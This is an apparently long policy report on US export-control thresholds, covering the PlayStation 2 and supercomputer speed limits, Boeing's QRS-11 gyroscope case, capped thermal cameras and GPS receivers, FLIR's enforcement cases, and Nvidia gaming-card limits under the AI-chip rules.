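
Japanese law required a license to export more than $472 worth of such goods, so a single console was exempt but a shipment of two needed permission. The penalty for violations was up to five years in prison or a fine of $18,900, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*, which cited the newspaper Asahi. Sony expected to get its permit and described the restrictions as little more than extra paperwork.

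On April 18, days after the story broke, the trade minister, Takashi Fukaya, announced simpler export procedures for the PlayStation 2. DVD Review's *Do they know what they want?* quoted his reason, that the console "is, after all, a general-purpose product". He did not speak of removing it from control. The console went on sale in the United States that October.

The export controls and penalties are well documented, but the idea of using console parts in missiles was speculation. MacRumors' *Sony Playstation 2* (2000) summarized a CNet article in which military analysts gave the Tomahawk cruise missile as a hypothetical example. A Tomahawk has to process images quickly to stay on target, and the console's graphics hardware was fast enough for that.

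### Why raw speed stopped working as a test

Raising the limit could not solve the problem of clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers that work together on one task. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) that researchers had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anyone could buy without a license. The Tier 3 limit was then 28,000 MTOPS. An Indian computing center on the Commerce Department's Entity List was advertising its own cluster design. Experts at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory cautioned that a cluster is harder to run than to build, because its owners must do by hand much of what a supercomputer vendor's software does automatically.

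MTOPS also overrated cheap chips. By the late 1990s, makers of ordinary processors were adding instructions that speed up sound, image and video processing by performing many low-precision calculations at once. Much of the G4's headline speed came from such instructions. The formula counted them, although they contribute little to weapons simulations and other scientific work, which need high precision. According to BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), this overstated the scientific ability of ordinary computers by as much as a factor of two.

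In April 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", which it measures in weighted teraflops (WT). A teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second. The new formula includes only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits, and it gives more weight to vector processors, the specialized chips in traditional supercomputers:

**Rating in WT = weight × clock speed in GHz × 64-bit results per cycle × number of processors ÷ 1,000**

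The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The limit for Tier 3 countries was 0.75 WT. BIS's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) works through a number of real machines, including these:

| Machine | Calculation | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server with four processor cores | 0.3 × 2.6 × 2 × 4 ÷ 1,000 | 0.006 WT |
| Any number of those servers joined by Ethernet | Same as one server | 0.006 WT |
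| Cray XT3, with 1,024 processors of the same speed on Cray's own network | 0.3 × 2.6 × 2 × 1,024 ÷ 1,000 | 1.6 WT |
| Cray X1E, with 1,024 vector processors | 0.9 × 1.13 × 16 × 1,024 ÷ 1,000 | About 17 WT |

An ordinary server ran at less than 1% of the permitted speed, so household computers were not going to cross the limit soon. The Cray XT3 also used commodity processors, but it needed a license because Cray had designed a special network to connect them. The rule does not add together the speeds of processors connected by standard networks, however many there are. BIS had therefore given up on controlling commodity clusters, and several in China already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers.

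A processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic rates zero under this formula, however fast it is. AI models mostly use shorter numbers, and the current limits on AI chips use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which includes operations on those numbers.

### The limits, edition by edition

The Tier 3 limit also appears in the de minimis rule. The rule's exemption did not cover foreign-made computers that exceeded the limit, contained controlled American chips other than memory, and were bound for a Tier 3 country. Successive editions of the Code of Federal Regulations therefore show how far the limit moved.

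| Date | Limit for Tier 3 countries | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS (civilian), 2,000 (military) | Rule creating the tiers |
| August 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS (civilian), 2,000 (military, rising to 6,500 in January 2000) | Rule in force when the G4 went on sale |
| Early 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS (civilian) | Presidential announcement |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS (all buyers) | 2001 edition |
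| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Presidential announcement |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Presidential announcement |
| April 2006 | 0.75 WT | 2010 edition |
| After 2010 | 8.0 WT | Later edition |
| January 2025 | No figure in the rule | Refers to control list entry 4A003.b |

The 8.0 WT figure comes from the Code of Federal Regulations' *De minimis U.S. content*. BIS's *De minimis U.S. content* (2025) refers to the control list, so BIS no longer has to amend the exemption each time it raises the limit.

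For embargoed countries, however, BIS left the limit unchanged. The de minimis limit for Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Sudan and Syria was 0.002 WT in 2010 and was still 0.002 WT when the Tier 3 limit had reached 8.0. A single processor core in a fast 2006 Dell server already exceeded 0.002 WT, with a rating of 0.00228. The control list also kept an entry for computers above 6 MTOPS, about the speed of Intel's 386 chip from the 1980s. BIS converted that threshold to 0.00001 WT. Personal computers therefore stayed on the list, in an entry that matters mainly for embargoed countries. Mass-market encryption ended up in much the same position.

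### What GAO found about the increases

The law required the president to justify each increase by explaining whether foreign suppliers already sold computers of the proposed speed, what military uses such computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO reviewed these justifications for years and repeatedly found them inadequate.

GAO first criticized the 1996 increase. Its report *Export Controls* (1998) concluded that the Stanford University study behind that increase lacked evidence that the computers were uncontrollable. The report supporting the later increase to 28,000 MTOPS covered 22 military applications, although an earlier study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 that ran at or below that speed.

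The increase to 190,000 MTOPS had the weakest basis. The administration predicted that computers of that speed, each with 32 Itanium chips, would be widely available by early 2002, and it named ten companies that would make them. When GAO checked with them for *Export Controls* (2002), only Unisys was producing such a machine, and several of the others saw no market for it. The prediction had come from the computer industry, and the Commerce Department had not done its own study of foreign suppliers. Defense officials told GAO that the figure was based on the market and what the administration believed it could control, not on military uses. The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS, so American companies could now freely export computers that their foreign competitors needed a license to sell abroad.

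Criticism continued under the new formula. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) could not determine why officials had chosen 0.75 WT over other figures, because they had not documented their reasoning. Of 29 computers that the Commerce Department had licensed under strict conditions since 2002, 28 would no longer need a license. Commerce and Defense replied that they had compared data from government, industry, universities and intelligence agencies, and that a full list of military uses was impractical because computers changed so quickly.

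### Is a rising limit a sensible policy?

William Reinsch, the Commerce Department's under secretary for export administration, defended the increases in July 1999. He argued that microprocessors "cannot be effectively controlled at lower levels" because they are easy to carry and are in almost every personal and business computer (U.S. Department of Commerce, 1999). On this view, limits should rise with the market so that officials can concentrate on the few machines that ordinary buyers cannot get.

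Commerce officials could not keep up with checks on hundreds of exported computers, so they had no prospect of tracking hundreds of thousands of desktops. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Increase in Computer Exports and Verifications* (1999) reports that they made just over 240 on-site checks in 1999, a year when companies sent nearly 700 high-performance computers to Tier 3 countries. By January 2002, more than 700 checks in China were overdue, partly because the Chinese government decided when they could take place. But officials received only 16 license applications in 2001 for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, few enough to examine properly.

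This defense is weak because the performance needed for military work doesn't rise with the market. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the Defense Department's computing needs. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency judged in 2001 that machines of 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to China's weapons designers. The Defense Department answered that computers become obsolete within three to six years, but GAO pointed out that a machine that is obsolete for the Pentagon can still be valuable to a country with nothing better.

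Each side was right about a different machine. Keeping the limit on the G4 would have achieved little, since a buyer refused one could link together slower computers that needed no license. The 32-processor server, however, was made by only one company, and the Defense Department found that Japan, the other leading exporter, had sold no computers of that class to China, Russia or India in 2001. The government therefore gave up a control on large servers that may still have been working, because of a sales forecast that proved wrong. Raising a limit only after a product is in the shops does little harm, because the control on that product has already failed. But this policy can only preserve a lead, not permanently keep any particular level of computing power out of foreign hands. The 2025 control on model weights, which also relied on a fixed number, for the computation used in training,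 would have faced the same problem.

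## A controlled gyroscope chip inside civil airliners

In the early 2000s, US officials controlled exports of some civil airliners because they contained the QRS-11, a two-ounce gyroscope chip also used in a guided missile. Under the State Department's see-through rule, every airliner containing the chip became a military item, and in 2006 Boeing paid $15 million to settle charges that it had exported such aircraft without licenses. Controls on computers, by contrast, were based on the speed of the whole machine.

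### The chip and the instrument

A gyroscope chip measures how fast an object is turning. The QRS-11 does this with one piece of machined quartz, about an inch across. A unit of BEI Technologies in Concord, California, made the chip and sold it for less than $2,000, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing pays $15 million fine* (2006). On Boeing jets, three of the chips sat in one instrument box and together tracked yaw, roll and pitch, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2005). The box was a standby instrument, which pilots use if their main displays fail.

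The problem extended beyond Boeing. The French company Thales made the standby instrument for several Airbus, Boeing, Bombardier and Embraer aircraft types, according to FlightGlobal's *US State Department alleges violations concerning export of micro-electromechanical technology in airliners*.

The same chip helped guide the Maverick, an American air-to-ground missile. In July 1993 the State Department determined that the chip's capabilities were inherently military, although more than 80% of the chips reportedly went into commercial products, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2006). FlightGlobal reported that the maker first developed the technology for commercial customers, but the Federal Register's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2016) describes the sensors as originally military.

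The State Department treated the standby instrument as a military item because it contained the chip, and then treated the airliner as one because it contained the instrument. The news site SpaceWar reported that instruments with the chip needed a license every time they moved to another country, a difficult requirement for a part installed in an aircraft. The State Department could not approve a sale to China unless the president issued a waiver, because Congress had suspended munitions licenses for China after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989.

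### What Boeing exported

According to the charges, as reported by SpaceWar, Thales told Boeing in 2000 that the instrument needed an export license. Boeing still sent 94 jets containing the chip abroad without licenses between 2000 and 2003, including 19 to China. Reports from 2005, based on a draft of the charges, gave figures of 96 aircraft and 27 spare instrument boxes.

The State Department also accused Boeing of making false statements. Managers had declared on shipping certificates that no license was required, even after the department had told the company otherwise. Boeing kept exporting after the department ordered it to stop, because its lawyers advised that the department had no jurisdiction over the aircraft. Much of the case was therefore about who had the authority to decide. Arms Control Wonk interpreted the charges that way in 2005, citing the department's complaint about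 Boeing's "blatant disregard" for its authority.

The dispute came to a head in the fall of 2003, when the licensing problem held up two 737s for China Southern Airlines. Boeing's chief executive, Phil Condit, asked for a waiver. On September 20, President Bush reported to Congress that it was in the national interest to lift the suspension for these sensors in commercial aircraft and in spare units, but the license requirements remained in place (Bush, 2003, *Waiver of Suspensions with Respect to the Issuance of Licenses for QSR-11*).

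### The 2006 settlement

On March 28, 2006, Boeing signed a consent decree, a binding settlement with the State Department. The Seattle Times and Corporate Crime Reporter's *Kid Gloves* (2006), which both quote the decree, put the penalty at $15 million. The maximum was $43 million. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the charges, but it expressed regret and accepted that the State Department decides which technologies count as defense items. It also had to appoint an outside official to oversee export compliance for two years and hire an outside firm to audit the work.

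The department decided against debarment, which would have cut Boeing off from government contracts, although three earlier settlements had failed to bring full compliance. It had returned more than $9 million of those earlier fines to help Boeing improve its procedures. Corporate Crime Reporter considered the new terms far too lenient for a repeat offender. Two suppliers, Goodrich and L-3 Communications, settled related charges for $7 million, according to Learn Export Compliance.

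The fine came to about $160,000 per jet, roughly 27 times the price of the three chips in each one. It was among the largest of its time under the weapons rules. The State Department has since imposed larger fines, including $79 million on BAE Systems in 2011 and $51 million on Boeing in 2024 over other exports, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Boeing Settles US Export Control Probe With $51M Fine, Compliance Commitments* (2024).

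### The compromise

The government had changed the rule before Boeing paid. In January 2004 the State Department gave up control of quartz sensors like the QRS-11 if they were an integral part of a civil aircraft's standby instrument or were exported solely for that use. Exporters had to get written confirmation for each type of sensor. On February 9 the department confirmed two versions of the QRS-11, and Commerce took them over the same day under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Licensing Jurisdiction for QRS11 Micromachined Angular Rate Sensors* (2004).

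After that, the treatment of the chip depended on where it was:

| Item | Department | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Chip for any other use | State | Munitions license |
| Chip exported solely for a civil standby instrument | Commerce | License for every country except Canada |
| Instrument or airliner containing the chip | Commerce | Anti-terrorism controls only |
| Technology for making the chip | State | Munitions license |

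Anti-terrorism controls alone require no license for China, so Boeing could now deliver its jets there without one.

BIS dropped most of the see-through rule's license requirements but kept its reach. It allowed no de minimis exemption for foreign-made instruments and aircraft containing the chip, so they stayed subject to the EAR "regardless of their percentage, by value, of U.S. content". An Airbus assembled in France with three of these chips could go to China without an American license, as a Boeing could. But if the buyer was in Iran, the chips alone brought the whole Airbus under US jurisdiction.

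The new arrangement covered the sensors only in backup instruments, but manufacturers had begun to put them in main instruments too. The State Department widened its exemption in June 2007 to allow this. Export Law Blog pointed out that the wider exemption would have no effect until BIS changed its own rule to match. BIS did so five months later with *Expanded Licensing Jurisdiction for QRS11 Micromachined Angular Rate Sensors* (2007), which also covered another version of the chip in automatic flight controls.

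BIS abolished the special treatment, including the zero threshold, at the end of 2016. By then neither department believed that any of these sensors still belonged on the revised munitions list. BIS had invited comments on the change and received none.

### What a value test would have done

Suppose BIS had applied its ordinary value test to a foreign-made airliner with three QRS-11 chips. The chips needed a license for every country except Canada, so they would have counted as controlled content. Boeing executives spoke of a $60 million jet, which gives this share:

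**3 × $2,000 ÷ $60,000,000 = 0.01%**

The usual 25% limit is 2,500 times the chips' share of the airliner's value, and the 10% limit for embargoed countries is 1,000 times that share. Other controlled American parts would add to the total, but the chips would make no practical difference to it. On these figures, a manufacturer could have put 7,500 of the chips in one airliner before they alone reached the 25% limit.

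The result changes if the manufacturer sells the instrument separately. Three chips together worth $6,000 make up 25% of the price of a $24,000 instrument, so a foreign instrument with the same chips and a lower price would have been subject to the EAR as a spare part. If the same instrument were installed in an airliner, the chips would have made up almost none of the aircraft's price.

Boeing's deliveries to China became legal in 2004 because BIS's practice was to classify the finished product, and civil airliners fell under an entry with only anti-terrorism controls. The value test could not have exempted Boeing's jets because they were made in the United States.

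### Price and military usefulness

The main objection to a value test is that a part's price is a poor guide to the harm it can do. A missile builder needs a handful of gyroscopes, whatever they cost and whatever product they came in. Another objection is that a percentage limit lets a more expensive product contain more controlled parts without a license.

The State Department's 2004 rule put other questions in place of price. According to the State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2004), officials would consider:

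- whether someone could take the sensors out undamaged and put them to a significant military use;
- whether diverting the sensors, alone or in small quantities, would threaten national security or foreign policy;
- what controls Commerce would apply to the finished system.

These questions are much closer to the actual risk, and Boeing had a reasonable answer to the first. Its executives argued that an enemy who wanted the chip had easier ways to get it than buying a $60 million jet and taking apart the flight box. That argument is persuasive for the aircraft but weaker for the 27 spare boxes, which a buyer could have opened without touching a jet.

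The case against measuring by value is stronger for model weights than for the gyroscope chip. Removing a chip yields only one chip, which careless work may destroy, while someone who extracts a model's weights needs only one phone to make unlimited copies. The model may also make up very little of a cheap phone's price, or have no separate price at all.

The see-through rule applied regardless of the chips' military usefulness. It covered the 19 jets that went to China and the 75 that went to other countries, no matter how hard the chips were to remove. Press accounts of the charges describe missing licenses and false paperwork. They don't describe a chip ending up in a weapon, but this is weak evidence of safety, because a government that stripped an instrument for parts would be unlikely to announce it. Still, the chip's military advantage was shrinking. By 2007, Export Law Blog noted,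 falling prices were bringing quartz sensors into the navigation and stability systems of ordinary cars.

This protection placed a considerable burden on the government and the industry. Two 737s needed a presidential waiver, three companies paid a total of $22 million, and the two departments issued at least five rules between 2004 and 2016 to manage one family of sensors. The China suspension also caused problems for other exports. In June 2008 the president had to lift it for temporary exports of athletes' competition firearms and some military gyroscopes, according to the White House's *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting on the Issuance of Temporary Munitions Export*.

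BIS nevertheless kept the idea after it dropped the QRS-11 exception. Its 2015 guidance describes "see-through carve-out" items, which are munitions-list parts that move to Commerce control once a manufacturer builds them into certain products, such as some military aircraft. BIS always counts these parts as controlled content. It allows no threshold when the finished product goes to a country under a US arms embargo, and it applies the ordinary 25% limit to other destinations. This seems a better design than the QRS-11 exception because the strictest treatment applies only where the buyer is the concern.

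### Designing out American parts

Manufacturers also complain that see-through rules give foreign aircraft makers a reason to avoid American parts, since a single one can make the whole aircraft subject to American permission. If a maker buys the part elsewhere, the United States loses both the sale and its control over the finished product. A rule that is too strict can therefore reduce the number of products it covers.

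Officials accept the argument. The 2016 rule that freed the QRS-11 was part of a wider reform begun under President Obama. According to the Federal Register, the reform aimed partly to give foreign manufacturers less reason to avoid American parts and services. Some companies that commented on the rule predicted that it would weaken the incentive to move production and research offshore. But these are statements of belief and purpose, and the companies had an interest in lighter controls.

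The QRS-11 case gives little support to the argument that strict controls lead foreign manufacturers to design out American parts. Thales used the chip in its standby instrument years after the State Department had classified it as military, and it knew by 2000 that the instrument needed a license. After 2004 manufacturers asked to use the sensors in more systems, although by then the rules had eased. To replace the chip, a foreign manufacturer would have had to find a part of similar quality, redesign the instrument and have aviation authorities certify it again, which may not have been worth the trouble for a chip costing less than $2,000. The threat to design out American parts is most credible where a good substitute already exists, which is also where strict controls protect the least.

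## Thermal cameras and satellite navigation receivers limited by design

The QRS-11 chips in Boeing's airliners worked as well as the ones in missiles, so officials had to decide whether to control the airliner. Makers of thermal cameras and satellite navigation receivers mostly avoided that problem by reducing the sensitive capability before sale, so shoppers in most countries could buy the weaker version without a license.

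### How frame rate and resolution sort thermal cameras

A thermal camera forms images from heat, so it works in complete darkness. Consumer models use a microbolometer, a grid of tiny detectors that warm slightly when infrared radiation hits them. The US control list classifies the grid as a focal plane array under ECCN 6A002.a.3.f. A camera containing one normally falls under 6A003.b.4.b, where national security and regional stability controls apply.

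Manufacturers usually avoid that entry by slowing the camera down. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online text as of August 2026, excludes any such camera with a maximum frame rate of 9 hertz (pictures per second) or less. The camera then falls under 6A993.a, which has only anti-terrorism controls. Makers of phone attachments and cheap handheld cameras therefore commonly sell models that run at 9 hertz or just under.

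Resolution matters only above 9 hertz. A faster camera stays in 6A003, and the number of detectors then affects which countries need a license:

| Camera | Entry | License |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 9 hertz, any number of detectors | 6A993.a | Not needed for most destinations |
| Above 9 and up to 60 hertz, with up to 111,000 detectors | 6A003.b.4.b | Not needed for Canada and about three dozen mostly allied countries |
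| Above 60 hertz, or more than 111,000 detectors | 6A003.b.4.b | Generally needed everywhere except Canada |

Department of Energy guidance lists two FLIR cameras that run at 30 hertz. The $5,400 security camera has 76,800 detectors (320 × 240), and the $6,000 camera core has 327,680 (640 × 512). Both fall under 6A003.b.4.b, but only the security camera can qualify for the lighter treatment in the middle row.

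The strictest row applies even to a low-resolution thermal camera if its frame rate is above 9 hertz and the buyer will build it into a civil product. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2009) that it could not judge the risk without knowing what the product was.

### What 9 hertz takes away

A car traveling at 72 kilometers per hour moves 2.2 meters between pictures at 9 hertz, but only 33 centimeters at 60 hertz. The 2009 rule's stated reason for controlling frame rate is that a faster camera records more of a moving object's path. A slow camera can find a heat leak in a wall, but it is much less useful for aiming at a running person or steering a fast drone by its picture.

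BIS still regards the slow cameras as militarily useful. eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) of certain cameras* requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that armed forces, national police or an intelligence agency will use a 9-hertz camera, unless the user is in one of a group of mostly allied countries. If a foreign manufacturer will build the camera into a military product, only Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom are exempt.

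### A speed limit meant for missiles

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position and speed from the signals of several satellites, and the same calculation can help steer a ballistic missile. In 1987 the United States and its main allies formed the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement to limit missile exports. Its control list came to cover receivers that worked both above 18 kilometers (60,000 feet) and above 515 meters per second (1,000 knots). The State Department's munitions list had a similar test, and makers of civilian receivers built in cutoffs to keep their products off the list. Users often call these cutoffs "CoCom limits", after the committee that coordinated Western export controls during the Cold War.

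The current American test, in ECCN 7A105, has no altitude threshold. It covers receivers that can navigate at more than 600 meters per second, but only if they were designed or modified for airborne use. As worded, it would not cover a phone's receiver, whatever speed the receiver could handle. Ordinary commercial receivers typically fall under 7A994, which is subject only to anti-terrorism controls. Receivers that decrypt the military signal remain under State Department control, and most receivers with antennas that adapt to resist jamming need a license.

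The speed test works well for ballistic missiles. Without air resistance, a missile with a range of 300 kilometers would have to reach about 1,700 meters per second, while an airliner cruises at about 250. Few dual-use products have such a wide gap between civilian and military needs.

The cutoff is a check in the receiver's firmware, the software stored on the device. Firmware writers have applied the old rule differently. Some receivers stop reporting a position when they pass either the altitude or the speed limit, so hobbyists lose track of slow weather balloons above 18 kilometers. Others stop only when they pass both. Small satellites, which travel at more than 7,000 meters per second, carry unrestricted receivers, and anyone can download open-source programs that turn a computer and a radio into one. A government able to build a missile could probably obtain an unrestricted receiver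 or write the software for one, so the cutoff is unlikely to have stopped a determined missile program.

The cutoff does not affect slow weapons. The Iranian-designed Shahed drones that Russia launches at Ukraine fly at around 50 meters per second, well below the limit, so an ordinary receiver can help guide one.

### Limits in the sensor and limits in software

A thermal camera with 160 × 120 detectors takes 19,200 readings per picture. Software can smooth the picture, but it cannot supply readings from detectors the camera does not have. Microbolometer detectors respond in roughly a hundredth of a second, fast enough for several times 9 hertz, so the 9-hertz cap on frame rate is often in the electronics or firmware instead.

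Some makers also limit resolution in software. In 2013, members of the EEVblog electronics forum discovered that FLIR's cheapest E-series handheld camera had the same sensor as a far more expensive model, and they restored the full resolution. FLIR had limited the camera for pricing reasons, not because of export rules, but export limits set only in software have the same weakness when customers want the restricted capability.

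BIS responded in 2009 by requiring a license, for every country except Canada, to export software that raises a thermal camera's frame rate above the 9-hertz limit. It explained that such software could upgrade cameras already abroad. The requirement, now in ECCN 6D003.c, applies to companies that sell the software. But the EAR's exclusion for published software has no exception for such software, so a program posted online for anyone to copy would apparently fall outside the EAR.

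The 9-hertz exclusion doesn't require the limit to resist tampering, but exclusions for some other products do. A thermal camera for passenger cars can be excluded from 6A003 at any frame rate if it works only in the intended car or at an authorized test facility, and if an active mechanism disables it when someone removes it from the car. Certain sensors that amplify faint light can be excluded from the controlled entry if removing the built-in limit would make the detector stop working.

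### The lock that FLIR never built

The best-documented enforcement case involved a promised tamper lock. In 2012 FLIR Systems, a thermal camera maker in Oregon, had a new microbolometer array small enough to fit a phone's camera socket. The government generally treated such arrays as military items, and FLIR wanted this one moved to the Commerce Department's list. Officials worried that buyers would put the arrays into weapon sights.

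According to BIS's *Settlement Agreement* (2021), FLIR told U.S. officials that its thermal imaging array would be "effectively useless" by itself. The company described a "handshake" encryption system that would let the array work only with FLIR's own camera electronics. In October 2013 BIS asked FLIR to verify this, and a senior compliance representative did. On December 4 the State Department ruled that the array fell under Commerce's jurisdiction, the first time the government had officially recognized such an array as non-military. FLIR never got the encryption system to work, and it sold cameras without it.

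FLIR's statements about customers were also misleading. Its application stressed the array's "commercial-only focus" and said FLIR had designed it for smartphones. Yet the company had been considering other markets since at least December 2012. In September 2013, while officials were still deciding, it took a pre-production camera to a defense trade show in London, where it worked with a Norwegian defense customer. FLIR made its first sale of cameras with the array to that customer, for tiny reconnaissance drones.

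FLIR reported the false statements itself several years later. In April 2021 it admitted two violations, agreed to pay $307,922 and had to complete two audits of its export compliance. BIS called the conduct "egregious" in *FLIR Systems Resolves Allegations of Misrepresentations made to BIS* (2021). Both charges concerned what the company told officials, not illegal exports.

Officials reviewed the array's less restrictive classification in December 2018 and upheld it, although they still had concerns about FLIR's original presentations. In 2013 they had asked for technical details and written confirmation of the lock, but the charges include no record of a sample being tested. Such a test would probably have exposed the missing feature.

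### Undervalued cameras and a Hong Kong address

FLIR, by then part of Teledyne, agreed in February 2026 to pay $1 million to settle a second case involving 19 violations, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Teledyne FLIR LLC*. Ten of the violations concerned the de minimis rule and its 25% limit on controlled American content.

FLIR sent camera kits from California to Sweden, where its subsidiary built them into cameras for China. When calculating the American share of each camera's value, FLIR counted only the focal plane array instead of the whole kit. Suppose a Swedish camera sold for $2,000 and contained a $600 American kit, of which the array was worth $400. FLIR's method would put the American share at 20%, so no license would be necessary, but the correct share would be 30%, which would make the camera subject to the EAR. FLIR also wrongly left out lenses because they would not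 have needed a license if shipped alone. BIS charged the company for nine exports from Sweden to China in 2017 and 2018.

The tenth violation was evasion. In 2018 FLIR and a Chinese drone manufacturer developed the Zenmuse XT2, a European-made camera for civilian drones that contained a controlled FLIR camera. They negotiated a "market collaboration fee", partly to raise the product's price until the American content fell below 25%. Because the 25% test was based on value, the companies had a reason to invent a fee that left the camera just as capable.

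Eight more violations involved cameras that were already limited. Between June and December 2024 a Teledyne FLIR subsidiary shipped cameras classified under 6A993.a, the entry that covers 9-hertz models, to an address in Hong Kong. BIS had just put it on the Entity List because of the address's links to the transshipment of sensitive goods to Russia. The order doesn't establish where the cameras ended up. The remaining violation was a failure to keep records that a license required.

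### Foreign makers and the war in Ukraine

Other countries were already making thermal cameras when BIS set its current thresholds. In 2009 BIS relaxed some of its rules, citing the growing number of foreign suppliers as one reason. Its *Critical Technology Assessment* (2012) counted 60 foreign competitors in uncooled cameras of this type, based on a survey of 45 American makers and sellers of night vision equipment. For the highest resolutions, above 310,000 detectors, 20 competitors were in Wassenaar Arrangement countries and 9 were elsewhere. China, which is not a member, had 8 competitors across all kinds of night vision equipment.

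The assessment also concluded that the number of detectors does not indicate military use, but its own figures are less clear. In 2010, military-only models made up 27 of 259 uncooled cameras in the lowest resolution class (10%) but 28 of 64 in the middle class (44%). Frame rate is a better-supported test, since companies reported that military sensors run faster than dual-use ones.

Both armies in Ukraine fly commercial drones with thermal cameras to find soldiers and vehicles at night. The thermal camera on one widely used model, the Mavic 3T from the Chinese company DJI, has 640 × 512 detectors and records at 30 hertz. An American company would need a license to export a comparable camera to almost any country. The American 9-hertz cap did not bind Chinese manufacturers unless their products were subject to the EAR, so it could keep faster American cameras out of ordinary shops while soldiers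 still used faster cameras made elsewhere.

### Why the speed cutoff lasted longer

The navigation cutoff survived in ordinary receivers because almost no customer notices it. Phones are not used at 600 meters per second, so a chipmaker loses no sales by putting the same cutoff in every chip, and few people have any reason to remove it. But anyone who pans a 9-hertz thermal camera across a room can see the picture stutter. Buyers will pay more for a smooth picture, which encourages hobbyists to remove the cap and foreign companies to sell cameras without one. Netscape's export browser had the same problem in the 1990s, because customers wanted stronger encryption and their copies already contained it.

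When customers want the missing capability, a limit lasts longer if the product never contained it. Buyers cannot add detectors that the factory left out, and AI developers hope for a similar result when they leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. Even a permanent limit is of little use if a competitor sells the full version. American chipmakers took the same risk with the reduced-performance graphics cards they designed for China.

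Even a limit that stays in place can also fail to prevent dangerous uses. A 9-hertz camera can show a soldier lying still in a field, and an ordinary navigation receiver can guide a slow drone. To prevent these uses, BIS has to restrict buyers rather than products, which depends on companies checking every shipment. Teledyne asked its screening software vendor about the new Hong Kong entries soon after BIS published them in June 2024, but its staff did not catch a shipment to the listed address until February 2025.

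## Gaming graphics cards and other mass-market chips

Nvidia stays out of the strict control entries much as camera makers do, by selling slower graphics cards. The company designs most of the world's leading AI chips and sells closely related chips to gamers. Its fastest gaming card has been under export control for China since late 2023, while the rest of its gaming range has stayed free of the AI-chip rules. In November 2026, BIS also began regulating the use of such cards in data centers that rent out computing power to Chinese companies.

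### How the rules separate a gaming card from a data-center chip

A graphics processor does thousands of small calculations at once. Games need this to draw pictures, and AI models need it to multiply large grids of numbers. BIS measures that ability with "total processing performance" (TPP):

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula doubles the figure because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. Anyone with a data sheet can therefore apply the formula by multiplying the advertised trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

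Nvidia's specifications for the GeForce RTX 4090, a $1,599 gaming card released in October 2022, give 330.3 trillion operations per second at 16 bits:

**330.3 × 16 = 5,285**

The card is twice as fast at 8 bits, which gives the same result. Nvidia also advertises a doubled figure for calculations that skip zeros, but the rules don't count that speedup.

The current limits come from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). ECCN 3A090.a covers a chip if it has either:

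- a TPP of 4,800 or more; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a "performance density" of 5.92 or more.

Performance density is the TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimeters. The second limit stops a seller from replacing one large chip with several small, efficient ones that each stay below a TPP of 4,800. A lower band, 3A090.b, covers weaker data-center chips and restricts them less.

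Most of these restrictions do not apply to gaming cards. A chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centers falls under the entry only if its TPP is at least 4,800, regardless of its performance density. The table applies these tests to five products, using Nvidia's published figures.

| Product | Sold for | TPP | Performance density | In 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 Ti | Gaming | 2,560 | 4.1 | No |
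| RTX 5080 | Gaming | 3,602 | 9.5 | No |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | 8.7 | Yes |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 6,704 | 8.9 | Yes |
| L40 | Data centers | 2,896 | 4.8 | Yes, lower band |

The L40 and the RTX 4090 use versions of the same chip. By BIS's measure, the L40 is little more than half as fast as the RTX 4090, but it is controlled because Nvidia sells it for servers. The RTX 5080 is faster than the L40 and has twice its performance density, but it is not in the export control entry because Nvidia sells it to gamers.

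This test depends heavily on the seller's intentions. Nvidia's software license for gaming cards forbids most data-center use, which supports the cards' classification, but nothing in the cards enforces the restriction. BIS trusts unfamiliar chip designers less. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers, unless the designer has official approval or other evidence, such as a low transistor count, rebuts the presumption. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule left designers in higher-risk countries fewer ways to rebut the presumption.

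Phone and laptop processors are well below the limits. Microsoft requires the AI processor in its Copilot+ computers to perform at least 40 trillion operations per second. At 8 bits, that is a TPP of 320, a fifteenth of the gaming-card limit.

### The RTX 4090 and its Chinese versions

The first AI-chip rule, in October 2022, did not cover the RTX 4090. It applied only to chips that combined high processing speed with connections to other chips running at 600 gigabytes per second or more, which gaming cards lack. Nvidia used the same gap for its data-center products, designing the A800 and H800 with slower connections for China.

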